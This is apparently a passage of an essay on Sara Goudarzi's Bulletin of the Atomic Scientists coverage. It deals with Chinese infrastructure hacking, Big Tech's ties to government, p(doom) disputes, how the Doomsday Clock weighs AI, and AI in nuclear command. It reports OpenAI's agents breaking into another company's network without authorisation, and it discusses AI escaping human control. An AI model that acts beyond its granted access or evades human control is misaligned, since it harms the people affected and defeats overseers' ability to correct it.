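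The two differ in what they imply about war. Salt Typhoon was espionage, which every large state practices. Volt Typhoon is harder to explain that way, because a water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want. *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that China has gone beyond spying and stealing and "laid the ground for hugely disruptive cyber operations" against Western infrastructure. On this reading, the hackers wanted to be able to shut down infrastructure during a future crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. Sanger had argued in *The Perfect Weapon* (2018) that states like cyberweapons because they are cheap, easy to deny, and able to hurt an enemy without provoking a full military response.

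Based on public descriptions, neither operation depended on AI. They relied on patience, stolen passwords and badly maintained routers. The interview is therefore part of Goudarzi's coverage of risks that exist without AI, although AI agents can also break into networks, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### Technology companies and the government

Two days after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) sent readers a newsletter with Goudarzi's "Trump's potential impact on emerging and disruptive technologies." She asked various experts what the new administration would do about AI, drones, and online misinformation and disinformation. The newsletter also carried an article by Steven Feldstein on whether technology magnates had more power than ever or people exaggerated their influence.

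Early in 2025, Trump withdrew President Biden's more cautious executive order on AI, and his administration gave the industry substantial support, according to *2025 Tech Year in Review* (2025) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The review presents this as the background to a year of technical progress, in which AI systems began to plan and carry out long tasks.

Goudarzi's year-end selection for 2025, "How Big Tech redefined governance and the economy in 2025," has a different emphasis. The Bulletin illustrated the announcement with a photograph of Trump laughing with Mark Zuckerberg at a White House dinner for technology leaders that September. The announcement says the companies' influence on government, and their "integration with" it, had become abundantly clear. It doesn't list the articles, and describes them only as exploring the AI revolution and the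 growing influence of powerful technology companies. Still, the framing implies that a well-drafted AI law is not enough if the companies it is supposed to regulate have become part of how the government governs, because someone independent also has to enforce it.

"Redefined" may overstate how much changed in one year. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), from a left-leaning British think tank, agrees that the companies belong to a ruling coalition with tremendous power. But it describes their "close, conflictual relationship" with the federal government as a structural feature of how the United States develops and funds technology. On that account, the dinner and the executives in the front row at Trump's inauguration made an old arrangement visible. Because the relationship is also conflictual, a photograph of a friendly dinner is evidence of access but doesn't tell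 us who got what they wanted.

In June 2026, Goudarzi edited an article about a case where the government's interests and a company's may well differ. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) discusses two models made by Anthropic and argues that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a port, but anyone who obtains a model's file can copy it, and a foreign customer may not need the file if the company lets people use the model over the internet. The argument is about which rules work, so someone who accepts it could want stricter or looser regulation of AI. It is Sherman's argument, although the article's link preview names Goudarzi.

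Other contributors to the Disruptive Technologies section have given the government conflicting advice. In a series of memos to Trump, Walter Scheirer asked for policies that focus on "real—not speculative—concerns," Ozan Ahmet Cetin recommended embracing open-source development, and Johnathan Falcone wanted specific guidelines for AI in nuclear command and control.

### Who gains from warnings of extinction

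Goudarzi's article that People's World ran on October 8, 2026, is also about the power of AI companies. She writes that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic "earlier this month," but Coxon left in September, so she must have written the article some weeks before it ran there. People's World tagged it with "corporate greed" and "propaganda," which are not necessarily her words.

Goudarzi describes Coxon, who warned that AI companies were racing toward human extinction, as one of several people who quit over safety. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a safety-minded company. Goudarzi traces Coxon's concerns to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good with one's resources, and to longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from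 extinction is a moral priority.

She mainly criticizes the probabilities that people in these circles give for AI destroying humanity, which they call *p(doom)*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at 25 percent in 2025, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, has suggested more than 10 percent. "How they have arrived at those numbers is unclear," she writes. Milanov, one of the critics she quotes, calls the whole subject science fiction. Widder, another critic, says that Anthropic and OpenAI "benefit a lot" from claims that their products might end humanity, because fear attracts investment and interest.

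Goudarzi is right that the numbers are personal judgments and that no accepted model produces them. But without such a model, nobody can calculate that the risk is small either. A government deciding how to regulate AI will have to rely on somebody's judgment, whether it treats the risk as high or low.

A week later, Alexander (2026) replied to this kind of argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, without naming Goudarzi. Alexander points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. These results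 make it hard to argue that the fear is peculiar to effective altruists, though opinions don't provide the scientific basis that Milanov finds missing.

Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that companies invented the danger to raise their stock prices, but much weaker against Widder's narrower claim that they benefit. A sincere warning can impress investors, and Coxon's resignation may have advertised Anthropic's models even though Coxon meant it as an accusation. Alexander also describes a popular theory that the companies want to persuade governments to trust only a few well-connected firms with dangerous AI. A law could have that effect whatever the executives believe, so a legislator needs to consider how the law would affect competition and outside oversight, as well as the motives of the people asking for it.

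## AI in the Doomsday Clock

The Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, not Goudarzi, sets the Doomsday Clock, after consulting the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. The title pages of the 2024 and 2026 Clock statements, *A moment of historic danger* and *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, credit the Science and Security Board and name John Mecklin as editor. No public record identifies Goudarzi as an author of either statement.

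In early 2026, Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, described the board's procedure to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Holz said that groups of specialists write papers on their own subjects and present them to the others. The members then ask whether the past year made the end of civilization more or less likely, and settle on a time by discussion. "There's no math involved," he said, and the time isn't a prediction.

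The Clock started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes. It stood at 90 seconds in 2023 and 2024, 89 in 2025 and 85 in 2026, the closest it has ever been. The way the Clock is set makes it impossible to work out how many of those seconds are due to AI.

Goudarzi has written about the Clock at least once, in the article on language models she wrote with Thomas Gaulkin. The Bulletin files it under Artificial Intelligence, Disruptive Technologies and Doomsday Clock. Both are staff members, so they weren't writing on behalf of the Board.

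### What the Board has written about AI

The Board moved the Clock from 100 seconds to midnight to 90 in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. Fortune (2023) called the Clock a Cold War relic in many ways, but listed the war, the climate and the pandemic, and not AI, as giving it "fresh relevance."

A year later, the Board called generative AI the most significant development in disruptive technology. The statement's technology section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024), reported that some respected experts feared AI posed an existential risk. The Board called this "highly contested" because other experts thought the risk was very speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. It didn't say which group was right.

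It made its own argument that AI can do physical harm only through a link to something that acts on the physical world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would threaten humanity's existence, but the threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI." The Board worried that people might make the bad decision to put AI in control of such systems.

That argument is weaker than it looks. A link to the physical world can be a person who follows a chatbot's instructions, or a computer network that nobody meant to open. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026 without anyone deciding to give them access. In the launch button example, removing either the chatbot or the weapons would prevent the disaster, so there is no good reason to blame only the weapons. Holz gave Shapira almost the same example, in which an AI in nuclear command hallucinates and launches weapons, but left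 open which technology was to blame.

The Board's position in 2024 was fairly close to Goudarzi's (2023) from the previous May. Both assumed that people decide what AI gets to do, and both reported the criticism that talk of extinction is a distraction. Goudarzi was slightly more skeptical. She called the more remote fears "science fictionish" and quoted Emily Bender mocking them, while the Board called the worried experts "respected." Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, said in February 2024 that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential." Nine months earlier, she had co-written the *Newsweek* article whose headline likened AI to the nuclear bomb.

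In January 2025, when the Board moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight, it listed the military use of AI among its concerns. In 2026, it included "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among several "apocalyptic dangers." It no longer used the words "highly contested," but it had not settled the question. *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the section on technology, doesn't discuss extinction or the loss of human control over AI.

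The Board had also become more pessimistic about regulation. In 2024 it welcomed the European Union's proposed rules, President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration endorsed by 28 countries, and a declaration on military AI endorsed by 51. In 2026 it reported that the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order and that Washington and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken its AI act.

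The Board's warning about disinformation barely changed. In both years, it feared that AI would corrupt public information so badly that societies couldn't deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Simon and Altay's finding that AI had little effect on recent elections counts against the strongest version of this fear. But the Board's claim is about whether a society can discuss its problems at all, which is harder to test than an effect on elections. Its most striking example in 2026 was President Trump sharing AI-generated videos about the "medbed," an imaginary medical device from a conspiracy theory. That example fits Simon and Altay's emphasis on politicians over technology.

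The Board's warnings about AI and biology became more specific over time. Tech.co's *What Is the Doomsday Clock and How Is AI Impacting It?* quotes the Board's 2024 warning that AI combined with biological technologies "may radically empower individuals to misuse biology." In 2026 the Board cited genome language models, which are trained on genetic sequences instead of text and can design new working viruses. It added that there were few safeguards and that surprise favors an attacker. Guerra returned to the subject that September, after scientists had shown that AI can help produce novel viruses. To turn a design into a weapon, someone would still have to make the virus and spread it. The biological danger that the Board described in the gravest terms in 2026 was "mirror life," which is built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in nature and doesn't depend on AI.

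### AI in weapons and nuclear command

In 2024 the Board was most concerned about lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention. The United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous, nonnuclear weapon systems within two years. By 2026 the Board's emphasis had moved to nuclear command. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support that decision. The Board replied that relying too heavily on systems nobody can see inside could be dangerous even if a human makes the decision. It asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines.

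Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending this agreement to every nuclear-armed state. But a promise about launch decisions doesn't obviously cover the software that sorts satellite images and reports before a president sees them.

The Bulletin's most developed 2026 article on the question is about that software. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI could cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin specializes in technology and security at Stanford. The Bulletin files the article under nuclear weapons. François Diaz-Maurin edited it, and Goudarzi isn't credited on it.

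Slovic and Lin start from "psychic numbing," the failure of human feelings to keep pace with the number of people suffering. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no more American troops killed. Among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent.

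The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the one that would kill 2 million fell to 5.1 percent, so a direct comparison made people notice the difference. But support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

The experiment didn't involve AI, but its participants judged badly despite having accurate casualty figures, so a more accurate AI system wouldn't be enough to protect a leader from the same mistake. Slovic and Lin add that AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. In their hypothetical military exercise, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads the movement as a sign of possible preparations. Slovic and Lin want institutions that restrain leaders even when AI puts them under pressure to act.

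The survey respondents were members of the public, so the results may not apply to a president, whose military advisers might correct for numbing or make it worse. The effect of comparing options seems the most worrying result for AI. A planning system that quickly produces a longer list of strikes could make one of them look reasonable even if it made no errors.

A reported incident made this more than a theoretical concern. In September 2026, Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) accused the technology industry of dreaming up doomsdays while a real one flared up between nuclear powers. In The Guardian, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender used the case to argue that policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted that nobody had yet independently verified the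 incident, so the headlines go further than the evidence supports.

Slovic and Lin's argument doesn't depend on the incident. They don't dismiss the fear of superintelligence, but they say a catastrophe could happen without it. This is a better position than calling the fear a distraction, since both dangers could be real. The Nobel laureates who met in Rome in July 2026 came closer to connecting the two dangers. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported that the laureates warned of an "AI-nuke nexus" that was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions.

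It is less clear how much AI itself would favor nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. That result is a good reason not to rely on chatbots for advice on nuclear strategy, but the commentary argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats.

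### Loss of control

Shapira had nearly the opposite complaint about the Clock. He thinks AI that escapes human control is the most likely cause of human extinction, and he told Holz that the Board had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals people don't want. He put the chance of losing control to a superintelligent AI by 2050 at about 50 percent.

Holz put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, with a great deal of uncertainty. Shapira called this "huge news" and said that nobody could learn it from the Clock statement. He also restated the figure as a chance of "extincting everybody," a stronger claim than Holz had made. Holz had accepted that people might lose the ability to turn an AI off, but said he was "more fuzzy" on what would happen next.

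Holz replied that the Board does discuss misalignment. "We may not explicitly list it," he said, but it is one reason the Board calls AI a growing concern, and the Board had it in mind when calling for regulation. He expected later statements to be more specific. Shapira then read out Board member Jon Wolfsthal's endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Holz basically agreed with the endorsement and said it was consistent with the Board's view that governments need to act.

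Shapira is right about the text. A reader of the 2026 statement learns about hallucinations, deepfakes and nuclear command, but not that the Board's chair sees a substantial chance of losing control of AI within 25 years. The members' unstated views don't help someone who has only the statement to read.

Holz had a better answer on whether AI should take priority over nuclear war. Shapira argued that the world could probably survive a few more decades of nuclear risk but would get no second chance with a superintelligent AI. Holz thought this was far too optimistic about nuclear weapons. He thought humanity had perhaps an even chance, at best, of surviving the Cold War, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired the week before. Thousands of warheads already exist, and a few people can order their use within the hour. Someone could accept Shapira's whole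 argument about AI and still want the Clock to be mostly about nuclear war.

The Board's method also leads it to give less weight to Shapira's concern. It judges what changed over the past year and tries to avoid forecasts, and the case for misalignment risk was, until recently, mostly a forecast. Yet Holz himself praised the Bulletin's founders for warning in 1945 of an arms race and more powerful bombs, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and very few of them. The founders would not have given that warning if they had waited for evidence. The Board will have evidence to consider for its next statement, since the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the company's two halts in training happened after the interview with Shapira.

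Holz also said he would not object to a pause in AI development, which he thought would probably be better for the world. Goudarzi had similarly suggested in 2023 that it might be time to put the brakes on AI. But Holz doubted that a pause was achievable and wanted work on regulation and safety to continue too.

### One time for every risk

Another possible objection is that the Clock combines too many different dangers. Nuclear war could end civilization in an afternoon, climate change works over decades, and nobody knows how quickly AI could do it, if it can. *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Its full title suggests nuclear winter as a closer comparison. A single time on the Clock doesn't distinguish these dangers or show when one has grown while another has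 shrunk.

Giving AI its own clock doesn't solve the problem. A contributor to TIME introduced an "AI Safety Clock" for uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, set at 29 minutes to midnight and described as "about halfway there." The two clocks have no common scale, so comparing that setting with the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds is meaningless, even though 29 minutes looks far safer.

Part of the Bulletin's answer, according to Holz, is that the risks can't be separated. To take an invented example, suppose the chance of nuclear war over some period is 5 percent if governments have reliable information and 20 percent if AI has filled their warning systems with errors. If the two situations are equally likely, the overall chance is 12.5 percent. Counting the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons separately would miss this increase. Holz is trying to write a "doomsday equation" that includes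 such interactions, and he has found that even mild ones change the result radically.

Holz acknowledged that the Board gets one number and can't publish a probability distribution over the Clock, so its message has to be simple. Asked for his own estimate, he said the chance of civilization ending from any cause within about a century was most likely 30 or 40 percent, perhaps up to 50, and that he would be shocked if it were below 20. Shapira suggested publishing a table that translates the Clock into probabilities, and Holz liked the idea. A table would make the Board's judgment easier to criticize, which is a good reason to publish one. Until then, the Clock is more useful for getting attention than for comparing risks. The Star's *Doomsday Clock* (2026) says readers who dismiss the Clock as a gimmick do so at their "own intellectual risk."

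The Bulletin's articles can include distinctions that the Clock leaves out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the Bulletin describes as an expert on AI governance, made the case for this work in its December 2025 issue, in "Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk." According to the abstract (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), AI already creates new global risks and worsens old ones, some of the world's most powerful companies are driving its development, and it is increasingly part of the rivalry between states. There has therefore "never been a greater need for independent voices" on its science, risks and governance, a role the Bulletin can play.

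The argument that the world needs the magazine is sound, even though the magazine has an interest in publishing it. Companies have products to sell, and governments want an advantage over their rivals. In her introduction to the issue's technology articles, Goudarzi quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls experts' disagreement about the next decade a "radical uncertainty overlaid on our global future." That disagreement makes a publication with no stake in the answer more useful to readers.

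It is harder for the Bulletin to be both independent and expert today than it was in 1945, when people who had helped build the bomb founded it. Many of the people who best understand the most advanced AI models work for the companies that make them. An outside magazine has to rely on what those companies disclose, on academic researchers with less access, and on former employees.
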